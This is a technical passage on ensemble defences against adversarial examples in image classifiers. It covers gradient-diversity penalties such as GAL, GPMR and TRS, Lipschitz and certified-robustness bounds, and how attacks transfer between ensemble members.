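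With $D$ inputs, at most $D$ gradients can all be perpendicular, which limits the number of fully independent members. This limit is high for images, which have thousands of inputs, but natural images vary in far fewer ways. Two members' gradients can be perpendicular because they differ in directions in which natural images don't vary, even though the members behave alike on real photographs. Ross and colleagues suggest comparing only the parts of the gradients that lie along directions in which the data vary.

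The penalty also makes training slower, because minimising it requires the derivative of a gradient. Ross and colleagues' training took about 1.5 times as long as independent training. Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, say that this second-order step adds heavy computation to existing gradient methods.

### The Gradient Alignment Loss

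GAL is a defence against black-box attacks that transfer from a substitute model. Kariyappa and Qureshi start from the highest cosine between any two members' loss gradients, since one attack can most easily fool the most similar pair. The maximum depends on only one pair at a time, which makes it slow to minimise, so they replace it with a smooth approximation:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla \ell_i, \nabla \ell_j)\big)$$

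Training on GAL also required a different activation function. The usual one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative values and has a slope of zero there, which puts many zeros into the input gradients and stalls training. Leaky ReLU avoids this by keeping a small slope for negative values.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested five-member ensembles of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The attacker's substitute was another five-member ensemble of the same design. With changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, GAL raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 28.8% to 58.4%. Under an iterated attack with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 50.0%. With changes of up to 0.09, accuracy under the iterated attack rose only from 6.3% to 11.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. The paper mentions training on noisy copies of the images only for the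 diverse ensembles, so the noise may explain part of the improvement.

Training on adversarial examples made for a separate, fixed model worked better than GAL alone, reaching 66.5% accuracy under the momentum attack at 0.03. Adding GAL raised this to 74.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.9% to 84.7%.

GAL's formula is lowest when the cosines between the gradients of $k$ members all equal $-1/(k-1)$, the same arrangement that GPMR aims for. Adam and Speciel likewise conclude that minimising the cosines leads there. Dabouei and colleagues argue that GAL instead pushes every cosine towards $-1$, which is impossible for more than two members, and that this makes training unstable. The strength settings may explain the instability better. When three members have perpendicular gradients, GAL at its usual strength pushes each cosine down about 12 times as hard as GPMR does at its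 CIFAR-10 setting.

A later variant compares saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the model's output for the true class. Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, put the cosines between these maps into the same formula as GAL. They argue that saliency maps leave out the wrong classes, while the loss gradient includes them. This is true if the maps are gradients of logits, but if they are gradients of probabilities, the cosines are identical to GAL's and any difference in results must have another cause, such as the higher $\lambda$.

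In Bogun and colleagues' tests on MNIST, three-member ensembles trained with saliency diversity kept 21.4% accuracy under white-box projected gradient descent at $\epsilon = 0.3$, compared with 14.4% for GAL and 2.9% for independent training. On CIFAR-10, no method exceeded 2.3% accuracy at the same $\epsilon$, which is about ten times the usual limit for those images. Training on MNIST took 18 minutes instead of four.

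### A bound from the average gradient

GPMR starts from a calculation: how large must a change be to lower every member's score for its predicted class by at least $\delta$? Let $g_i$ be the gradient of member $i$'s score. If the scores are approximately linear near the image, the attacker needs a change $r$ with

$$g_i \cdot r \le -\delta \quad \text{for every member } i$$

Averaging these conditions gives $\bar g \cdot r \le -\delta$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. Since $\bar g \cdot r$ cannot be lower than $-\|\bar g\|\,\|r\|$, the change must satisfy

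$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\delta}{\|\bar g\|}$$

Now suppose that every gradient has length $l$ and every pair meets at the angle $\varphi$. The squared length of their sum is $kl^2 + k(k-1)l^2\cos\varphi$. Dividing by $k^2$ and taking the square root gives the length of the average:

$$\|\bar g\| = l\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\cos\varphi + 1}{k}}$$

Inserting this into the previous bound gives Dabouei and colleagues' result:

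$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\delta\sqrt{k}}{l\sqrt{(k-1)\cos\varphi + 1}}$$

An attacker can reach this bound by moving against the average gradient, because in this symmetric arrangement the move lowers every score equally. (The published theorem uses absolute values and so also counts changes that raise some scores and lower others. The bound fails for those, but an attacker needs all the scores to fall.)

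For three members, with $\delta$ and $l$ both set to 1, the bound gives:

| Angle between gradients | Cosine | Length of average gradient | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 110° | −0.34 | 0.32 | 3.08 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0 | Infinite |

When the gradients of three members point in the same direction, fooling all three takes no larger a change to the input than fooling one. When the gradients are perpendicular, the change must be 1.73 times as large. When they are 120 degrees apart, they cancel, and no direction lowers all three scores. For example, moving one unit against the first gradient lowers the first score by 1 but raises each of the others by 0.5. The bound on the required change rises steeply as the angles approach 120 degrees, so small errors in the angles have a large effect on it there.

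### Why the lengths matter

GPMR uses two regularisers. One pulls every cosine towards its target, and the other pulls the gradients' lengths towards their mean:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\cos(g_i, g_j) + \frac{1}{k-1}\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i\Big(\|g_i\| - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \|g_j\|\Big)^2$$

Training minimises the members' average cross-entropy plus $\lambda_{\text{div}} L_{\text{div}} + \lambda_{\text{eq}} L_{\text{eq}}$.

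The second term is necessary because the ensemble averages its members' scores. Suppose three gradients are 120 degrees apart but have lengths of 10, 1 and 1. The angles are ideal, so $L_{\text{div}}$ is zero, and no small change lowers all three scores. But moving one unit against the first gradient lowers the first score by 10 and raises the others by only 0.5 each. The average falls by 3, so the attacker can defeat the ensemble by attacking a single member.

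Dabouei and colleagues observed this with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest input change that alters a prediction. Without the equalisation term, successful attacks on ensembles of two, three and four members fooled on average 58%, 37% and 34% of the members. The last figure is about 1.4 of the four members per image. With stronger equalisation, attacks had to fool a larger share of the members to succeed.

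According to the paper, $L_{\text{eq}}$ equalises the gradients without minimising them, so it does not overlap with defences that shorten gradients. But $L_{\text{eq}}$ also falls if every gradient shrinks by the same factor, and halving all the lengths reduces it to a quarter. A network can shorten the gradients of its probabilities just by becoming more confident, since the softmax is nearly flat at high confidence. That would weaken gradient-based attacks without moving the boundary between classes.

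### GPMR's results in 2020

Dabouei and colleagues compared three-member ResNet-20 ensembles. GPMR slightly raised the error on unaltered images, and GAL raised it more.

| Dataset | Independent | Adaptive diversity promoting | GAL | GPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.36% | 0.31% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.94% | 6.85% | 9.16% | 7.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.72% | 30.41% | 36.42% | 31.05% |

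On CIFAR-10, individual GPMR members had error rates about one percentage point higher than independently trained members. Averaging the members removed most of this difference. How much GAL reduces accuracy seems to depend on the implementation, because Bogun and colleagues measured 91.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with both GAL and independent training.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under white-box attacks.

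| Attack | Independent | Adaptive diversity promoting | GAL | GPMR, two members | GPMR, three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 35.2% | 60.4% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 66.8% |
| One step, $\epsilon = 0.04$ | 18.0% | 48.7% | 32.9% | 45.8% | 60.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 23.1% | 49.2% | 36.9% | 53.8% | 64.9% |
| Iterated with momentum, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 24.2% | 54.6% | 47.6% | 58.4% | 66.8% |
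| Carlini–Wagner, $c = 0.1$ | 18.5% | 25.4% | 20.4% | 27.3% | 35.1% |

An ensemble of three GPMR members did best in every row, and an ensemble of two did better than one of three GAL members. On CIFAR-100, where adaptive diversity promoting had helped less, GPMR raised accuracy under projected gradient descent at $\epsilon = 0.01$ from 11.4% to 29.2%, compared with 17.8% for adaptive diversity promoting. Projected gradient descent and the momentum attack each ran for only ten steps, so these figures may overstate the ensembles' robustness to longer attacks.

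Adversarial training and GPMR should complement each other, because adversarial training shortens the gradients, which reduces $l$ in the bound, while GPMR widens the angles between them. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on projected-gradient examples alone had 32.1% accuracy under a projected-gradient attack at $\epsilon = 0.02$, and adding GPMR raised this to 57.7%. For networks trained on one-step examples, adding GPMR raised accuracy under the same attack from 25.6% to 55.1%.

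The basic iterative method, which is essentially projected gradient descent without the random start, was unexpectedly weak against the ensemble that combined GPMR with training on projected-gradient examples. It left accuracy at 68.5%, compared with 57.7% for the attack with a random start. Without GPMR, the basic iterative method was the stronger attack. The reversal may occur because GPMR makes the gradient at the original image a poor guide for the attack.

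### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes an attacker who must fool every member. In practice, fooling some of them is usually enough, as Dabouei and colleagues acknowledge. A majority vote, for example, fails once most members are wrong, which is also the condition that *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) uses in its analysis of attacks on ensembles. An attacker can then pick the smallest sufficient group and apply the bound to that group alone. In units of $\delta/l$, the smallest changes are:

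| Members | Members to fool | All gradients perpendicular | Gradients at the widest common angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.73 | Infinite |
| 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.24 | 3.16 |

With three members, the bound falls from infinity to 2 if an attack has to fool only two of them instead of all three. For any odd number of members, going from perpendicular gradients to the widest angle that all pairs can share increases the change needed to fool a bare majority by about 41%. This increase is still useful, but much smaller than the original bound suggests.

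The original assumption would hold if the ensemble rejected every input on which its members disagreed. Dabouei and colleagues tested a less strict rule, which flags an image when the members' probabilities for the predicted class vary too much. The AUC for distinguishing images attacked by projected gradient descent from ordinary images was 0.98 with GPMR and 0.93 with GAL. However, these were standard attacks, and an attacker who knew about the check could also try to keep the members in agreement.

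Adam and Speciel measure diversity by the share of directions that lower every member's score. This share is one half for identical members, one eighth for three members with perpendicular gradients, and zero for three members whose gradients are 120 degrees apart. Unequal angles of 100, 120 and 140 degrees in one plane also give zero. In tests on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, ensembles with a lower share tended to be harder to fool.

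However, the measure ignores how robust or accurate the members are. Adam and Speciel give the example of an ensemble in which each member predicts its own fixed class, whatever the input. The ensemble is useless, but its score is perfect because no attack can make all the members wrong and every gradient is zero. They also note that three copies of one adversarially trained network might resist attacks better than three diverse ordinary networks, despite a worse score.

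The general bound, $\delta/\|\bar g\|$, allows gradients of unequal length, but the version with $l$ and $\varphi$ requires equal lengths and equal angles. Both versions also require the scores to be close to linear over the whole distance that the attacker moves. Dabouei and colleagues found that the smallest change that fooled an ensemble of four GPMR members on CIFAR-10 was 2.5 times the smallest change that fooled its most robust member. Four perpendicular gradients would give a ratio of 2 if the attacker had to fool all four members, and the widest common angle would make the ratio infinite. The measured cosines were close to the value at that angle, so the theory predicts much more protection than the experiment found. Curvature probably explains part of the gap, and some of the rest is probably because an attacker doesn't need to fool all four members.

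### When the average gradient vanishes

At GPMR's optimum, the members' gradients cancel and the bound is infinite, but the ensemble may still be unsafe. If the ensemble averages the same scores whose gradients cancel, its own gradient is zero too. If that were true for every image, the ensemble would give every image the same scores and couldn't tell a cat from a truck. The gradients can therefore cancel only around some images, and the score for the right class has to fall somewhere beyond them, at a distance the bound doesn't measure.

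A single input is enough to show the problem. Suppose two members have the scores

$$f(x) = 1 + x - 4x^2, \qquad g(x) = 1 - x - 4x^2$$

where a positive score is correct. At $x = 0$ the slopes are 1 and −1, so they cancel and the bound is infinite. But the average score is $1 - 4x^2$, which reaches zero at $x = 0.5$, and by $x = 0.7$ both members are wrong. Either member alone can be fooled by a change of 0.39, so the ensemble is about 28% harder to fool.

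An attack that relies on the gradient at $x = 0$ fails because it has no direction to follow. An attack that starts at $x = 0.01$ finds a slope of −0.08 and can follow it outwards until the ensemble is wrong. The first attack's failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness. For the same reason, *TRS* (2021) combines gradient diversity with a limit on how quickly gradients can change. It proves that perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent attacks from transferring.

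Tests of transfer also show that a gradient penalty can leave members with shared weaknesses. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a three-member GAL ensemble and found that more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of its members. Even where the linear approximation holds, gradients explain only part of an attacked ensemble's loss. In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) use that approximation to split the loss into the members' average loss under attack, a gradient diversity term, a prediction diversity term and a cross term.

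### Networks with random weights

Lee and colleagues apply gradient diversity to a network that draws new random weights for each prediction, so it resembles a very large ensemble. An attacker cannot know which weights the network will use, but can sample several sets and follow their average gradient. To first order, a step of size $\alpha$ increases the expected loss by at most $\alpha M \rho$, where $M$ is the length of the longest gradient and $\rho$ is the length of the average gradient direction. The attack weakens as the gradients cancel, as with GPMR.

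GradDiv offers three regularisers. One penalises the average cosine between sampled gradients, and another penalises an estimate of how tightly their directions cluster. Both are lowest when the directions cancel out. The third uses a determinant, as adaptive diversity promoting does, but applies it to gradients instead of predictions. It is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular, in which case the average of three unit-length directions has length 0.58 instead of zero. The third did best on CIFAR-10 validation images.

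The size of the improvement depended on the attack. Lee and colleagues added GradDiv to an adversarially trained network with random weights and tested it at $\epsilon = 8/255$. When projected gradient descent used a single sampled network throughout, GradDiv raised accuracy from 66.3% to 75.7%. When the attack averaged the gradients of ten sampled networks at every step, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 45.9% (standard deviation 1.7 points). Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 75.8% to 77.5%.

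Lee and colleagues also looked for signs that misleading gradients had caused the gains, such as a one-step attack lowering accuracy more than an iterated one. When the attacks used gradients averaged over ten networks, the iterated attack was stronger, leaving 45.9% accuracy compared with 63.3% for the one-step attack. With gradients from a single sampled network, the one-step attack was stronger, leaving 71.3% accuracy compared with 75.7% for the iterated attack. The extra steps may have tailored the perturbation to that one network, making it less effective against the others.

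## Lipschitz bounds and the transfer of attacks between members

An ensemble's accuracy under one attack measures at best its robustness to that attack, and a stronger attack may reduce accuracy further. A Lipschitz bound guarantees that no attack within a certain distance of an image can change the prediction.

### The radius that a margin guarantees

Suppose a network's logits have the Lipschitz constant $L$, so a change of length $r$ to the image moves the list of logits by a distance of at most $Lr$. The margin $m$ is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close this gap, and the shortest way is to lower the top logit and raise the runner-up by $m/2$ each. The list of logits then moves by $\sqrt{(m/2)^2 + (m/2)^2} = m/\sqrt 2$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

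$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt 2\,L}$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* for changes measured by Euclidean length, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers other measures of length.

With logits of 6, 3 and 1 and $L = 2$, the margin is 3 and the guaranteed radius is 1.06. An input change of that length could at worst make the top two logits equal, at 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.019 produces a change of this length.

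Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the network more confident, but it also multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 10, so the radius stays at 1.06. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant. The difficulty is knowing the constant and keeping it small relative to the margin.

### Averaging the logits of several members

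The Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants, so the average of several members' logits has a constant no larger than the average of the members' constants. The same formula then gives a radius for the ensemble, using the margin of the averaged logits.

| Logits of the two members | Their constants | Averaged logits | Margin | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
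| (6, 3, 1) and (6, 3, 1) | 2 and 2 | (6, 3, 1) | 3 | 1.06 |
| (6, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 3) | 2 and 2 | (6, 2, 2) | 4 | 1.41 |
| (6, 3, 1) and (6, 3, 1) | 2 and 10 | (6, 3, 1) | 3 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the members have different runners-up, which increases the ensemble's margin and radius. In the third row, one very sensitive member reduces the guarantee to a third of what the other member has alone.

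The average of the members' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the ensemble's constant because it ignores the directions of the gradients. For example, $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ each have a constant of 1, but their average has a constant of about 0.71 because their gradients are perpendicular. At the point (1, 1), each member has a score of 1 and can fail after a change of length 1, while the average fails only after a change of length 1.41. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) seeks this reduction in the constant by choosing each member's weight. With only a few models to choose from, equal weights do not guarantee it.

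Other ways of combining members can lose the guarantee altogether. A cascade consults its members in turn and returns the first certified answer. Mangal et al. (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found that this certificate is unsound for the cascade, because a different member may be the first to certify an answer at a nearby input, and that answer may be different.

### Why bounds on layers multiply

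Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network takes too much computation, so researchers bound each layer and multiply the bounds. If the first layer stretches a change by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the two together stretch it by at most 6. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give a combined bound of 1,024. For a linear layer, the largest stretching factor is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and for ReLU it is 1.

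A network's Lipschitz bound can exceed 1 even when every layer's bound is limited to 1. Each block of a residual network adds its input to the output of its layers, so a block whose layers are all limited to 1 has a bound of 1 + 1 = 2. ResNet-18 has eight such blocks, so the bound for the whole network is 2^8 = 256.

The product of the layers' bounds can also be far higher than the network's true constant, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles $x_1$ and halves $x_2$, and the next does the reverse. The product of their bounds is 4, but the true constant is 1 because the two layers together leave every input unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product for an ordinary network was about 40 times the true constant. They used the steepest gradient they could find in place of the true constant, which may overstate the ratio.

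Tsuzuku and colleagues tighten the guarantee through training. They add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the logit of every wrong class, so the network must classify each training image with enough margin for a radius of $c$. If $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless as a classifier. Until recently such methods struggled with large networks, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and one to two billion parameters on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, they certified up to 8% more than earlier Lipschitz networks.

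### The slope and the change of slope

The Lipschitz constant of a model limits how steep it is. The Lipschitz constant of its gradient, usually called $\beta$, limits how quickly the steepness and its direction can change:

$$\|\nabla \ell(x_1) - \nabla \ell(x_2)\| \le \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

A model with a small $\beta$ is called smooth. The two constants are easy to confuse, but one can be large while the other is small:

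| Function | Lipschitz constant $L$ | Smoothness constant $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $100x$ | 100 | 0 |
| $0.01\sin(100x)$ | 1 | 100 |

The first function is steep, but its gradient is the same everywhere. The second is never steeper than 1, but its slope can go from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.03, so we can infer little about its behaviour nearby from its gradient at one point. This matters for methods that compare gradients, because they usually do so only at the training images.

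### Two ways to count transfer

Let $x'$ be an attacked version of an image $x$, made to fool model $F$, and let $G$ be another model. *TRS*, whose name stands for "transferability reduced smooth", defines transferability as a joint probability, the chance that both models are right on the original and wrong on the attacked image:

$$P\big[F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x') \ne y,\; G(x') \ne y\big]$$

(In a targeted attack, both must output the class that the attacker chose.) Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity*, use a conditional probability instead, which they call the transferability rate:

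$$P\big[G(x') \ne y \;\big|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x') \ne y\big]$$

The conditional rate counts only attacks that have already fooled $F$, and it can move in the opposite direction to the joint probability. Suppose $F$ and $G$ both classify 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack fools $F$ on 450 of these, and 360 of the altered images also fool $G$. The joint probability is 36% (360 of 1,000) and the conditional rate is 80% (360 of 450). If better training leaves only 90 successful attacks on $F$, of which 81 also fool $G$, the joint probability falls to 8.1% while the conditional rate rises to 90%.

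An ensemble needs attacks to transfer poorly between its members, and each member must also be hard to fool. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that, if attacks fool members independently, the chance of defeating the majority can fall exponentially as the ensemble grows. An attack with a 30% chance of fooling each member would defeat the majority 21.6% of the time in a three-member ensemble and 9.9% of the time in a nine-member one. If the chance of fooling each member were 70%, those figures would be 78.4% and 90.1%, so adding members would make the ensemble easier to defeat.

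### The bounds in TRS

*TRS* bounds the joint probability from both sides. For targeted attacks with a change of length up to $\epsilon$, the upper bound is

$$P \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two models' average losses on unaltered images. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is either model's lowest loss for the attacker's target class before the attack, $B$ is the greatest length of the loss gradients, and $S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

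To succeed, the attacker must lower the target-class loss of both models. A step of length $\epsilon$ can lower one model's loss by up to $\epsilon B$ if it follows that model's gradient, but it cannot follow two different gradients at once. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step has a cosine of at most $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with at least one of them, which is the source of the square root. Curvature can lower each model's loss by up to a further $\beta\epsilon^2/2$.

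For average losses of 0.05, $\ell_{\min} = 4$, $B = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound comes to:

| $\beta$ | Identical gradients ($S = 1$) | Perpendicular gradients ($S = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 12.6% |
| 10 | No bound | No bound |

Perpendicular gradients lower the limit in the first two rows, but at $\beta = 10$ curvature alone could contribute so much to the attack that the theorem guarantees nothing.

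The lower bound has more terms. For an attack that always fools $F$ and two models that make no errors on unaltered images, it simplifies to

$$P \ge \frac{c_G - c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2 - 2S'}}{c_G + \epsilon}$$

where $S'$ is the lowest cosine between the gradients and $c_F$ and $c_G$ depend on each model's losses, gradient lengths and smoothness. More similar gradients raise this minimum, and a larger $\beta$ loosens it. It is a weak guarantee, though. Because $c_F$ is a maximum over all images and $c_G$ a minimum, two identical models give a value of zero or less whenever the denominator is positive, even though every attack transfers between them. The lower bound is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

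The earlier members $f = 1 + x - 4x^2$ and $g = 1 - x - 4x^2$, whose gradients cancel at $x = 0$, show why smoothness is necessary. Changing $x$ by 0.64 is enough to defeat both. If the curved term is ten times smaller, $0.4x^2$ instead of $4x^2$, an attacker has to change $x$ by 3.27. The same thing can happen with images when two members' decision boundaries run side by side with small ripples. The members' gradients may be perpendicular almost everywhere, yet one small step crosses both boundaries.

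### How TRS trains its members

For each pair of members, *TRS* adds two penalties to their average cross-entropy:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla \ell_F, \nabla \ell_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\|\nabla \ell_F(\hat x)\| + \|\nabla \ell_G(\hat x)\|\Big)$$

The first, like the squared cosine of Ross and colleagues, is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. For the second, projected gradient descent changes each training image by up to $\delta$ per pixel, searching for the point where the gradients are longest. Training then shortens the gradients at that point.

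The second penalty is a proxy for smoothness. It penalizes the length of the loss gradient, whereas $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient changes. For example, the function $100x$ is perfectly smooth because its gradient is constant, but the penalty on it would be large. *TRS* relies on earlier results showing that shorter gradients also limit $\beta$ in common networks.

An experiment with CIFAR-10 ensembles tested reduced versions of the method. One used only the cosine penalty. Another also penalized gradient lengths at the training images, but omitted the search around those images.

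| Attack | Cosine only | Cosine and length at the image | Full TRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 56.1% | 35.8% | 44.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 0.0% | 15.7% | 50.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 0.0% | 0.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine penalty alone gave the best result against a one-step attack but no protection against a fifty-step attack of half the size, as one would expect if the gradient at the image had become a poor predictor of the loss around it. Searching the neighbourhood of the image accounted for most of the difference between the second and third columns. In a further comparison, the smoothness term contributed slightly more than the cosine term, but the ensemble needed both.

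Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, penalise curvature itself. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes in every direction, but for a CIFAR-10 image it has more than nine million entries. They therefore use differences between gradients to estimate its effect on chosen directions. A second term in the loss spreads out the members' gradients. They report better robustness than earlier ensemble defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

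### Certified robustness of diverse ensembles

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee up to a given radius. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, ask what an ensemble needs for such a guarantee. Let $\bar m$ be the members' average margin between the true class and a rival, and $\bar g$ the average gradient of these margins. If every member's scores have smoothness $\beta$, no change shorter than $r$ can make the rival win provided that

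$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\bar m}{r} - \beta r$$

Replacing the minus sign with a plus makes the condition necessary instead of sufficient. For linear members, $\beta$ is zero, the two conditions coincide, and the largest safe radius is $\bar m / \|\bar g\|$. The bound in GPMR is of the same kind and becomes infinite when the gradients cancel, but the term in $\beta$ keeps the radius finite. In the example with $f$ and $g$, treat each score as a margin between two class scores with $\beta = 4$. At $x = 0$ the average gradient is zero and the average margin is 1, so the sufficient condition guarantees a radius of 0.5, which is exactly where the average score reaches zero.

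Ordinary networks are not smooth enough for the condition to be useful, so Yang and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has probability $p$, the prediction is guaranteed not to change within a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.82 for $p = 0.95$. Since $p$ is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with 99.9% confidence in these experiments.

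Averaging a model's class probabilities over the noise limits both constants. The Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$, and the paper proves that $\beta$ is at most $2/\sigma^2$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, these limits are 1.6 and 8.

Diversity-regularised training (DRT) has one penalty on the length of the sum of two members' margin gradients and another that enlarges the margins. The first penalty falls when the gradients shrink or point in different directions. Both penalties apply only where the two members classify the noisy image correctly. The table compares a single network, three networks without DRT and three with it, all trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

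| Dataset and radius | Single network | Three members | Three members with DRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 68.9% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 15.7% | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet, 0 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 27.0% | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 20.4% | 22.0% | 23.2% |

On CIFAR-10, DRT improved certified accuracy at every radius. On ImageNet, it gained one or two points at the larger radii but lost more than five at radius zero. Yang and colleagues also adapted adaptive diversity promoting and GAL to this setting. DRT's certified accuracy at large radii was 6 to 10 points higher than that of these adapted methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

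They call the gain from a plain ensemble marginal. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) are more positive about members that differ only in their random seed in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. Averaging the logits of 3 to 10 such networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best member on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The findings are compatible, because a rise from 21.9% to 24.2% is also a relative gain of about 10%.

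Horváth and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging the members, which reduces the variance of the margin under noise by the same factor as for correlated errors in regression. When the average margin is positive, less variance means that fewer noisy copies end up in the wrong class, so $p$ and the radius increase. Classifying more noisy copies with one network gives a more precise estimate of $p$ but doesn't increase it. The averaging rule can also matter. In *CEAR* (2026), geometric averaging worked best when predictions under noise were stable, and a robust weighted average became better as uncertainty grew.

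### More robust members, more transfer

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues restricted the Lipschitz constants of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 by limiting the spectral norm of every layer to a chosen value, which they call clipping. As they lowered the limit, the individual networks became more robust, but the conditional transferability rate between them rose, which works against the safety of the ensemble. This happened with and without batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a layer.

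They motivate the result with a proposition. Let $R_F$ and $R_G$ be the average losses of the two models, and let both losses have the Lipschitz constant $L$. For attacks of length up to $\epsilon$ made against $F$,

$$\big|R_F(x') - R_G(x')\big| \le 2L\epsilon + \big|R_F(x) - R_G(x)\big|$$

The attack can change the losses of $F$ and $G$ by at most $L\epsilon$ each, so it can widen the gap between them by at most $2L\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 2 for $L = 10$ and 0.2 for $L = 1$. If the gap has to stay small, an attack that raises the loss of $F$ must also raise the loss of $G$.

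This makes higher transfer plausible but does not prove it. The gap may already have been well below the old upper bound, so lowering the bound need not shrink the gap. A small gap can also mean that both models resist the attack, since neither loss can rise by more than $L\epsilon$. At $L = 0$ the attack changes neither loss, so there is nothing to transfer. Models with similar average losses can also fail on different images. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues therefore call the link a conjecture and base it on their experiments.

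They suggest that clipping leaves the networks fewer ways to fit the data and so makes them more alike. Selection could also raise the conditional rate, even if the models had not become more similar. Once $F$ is harder to fool, the attacks that still succeed may be concentrated on images that are difficult for every model.

Black-box tests give some support to the idea that clipped networks share weaknesses. When the attacker's substitute was an ordinary network, a clipped ensemble kept 39.0% accuracy and an ordinary ensemble kept 19.3%. When the substitute was also clipped, the accuracies were 13.9% and 13.6%, so clipping gave almost no advantage.

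This result and that of *TRS* can both be correct for what each paper measures, though they seem to conflict because *TRS* shortens gradients to reduce transfer. *TRS* combines this with a cosine penalty, its theory concerns $\beta$ rather than $L$, and its joint probability falls whenever fewer attacks succeed against the first model.

### How LOTOS separates matching layers

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues propose layer-wise orthogonalisation for training robust ensembles (LOTOS) to keep the benefit of clipping without the extra transfer. A linear layer's top singular vector is the input direction that the layer stretches most, so an attacker affects the layer most by changing its input in that direction. LOTOS trains matching layers of different members to be most sensitive to different directions.

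Let $v$ be the top singular vector of a layer in one member, and $v'$ that of the matching layer in another. The method feeds each vector into the other member's layer and penalises any output longer than a threshold $\tau$:

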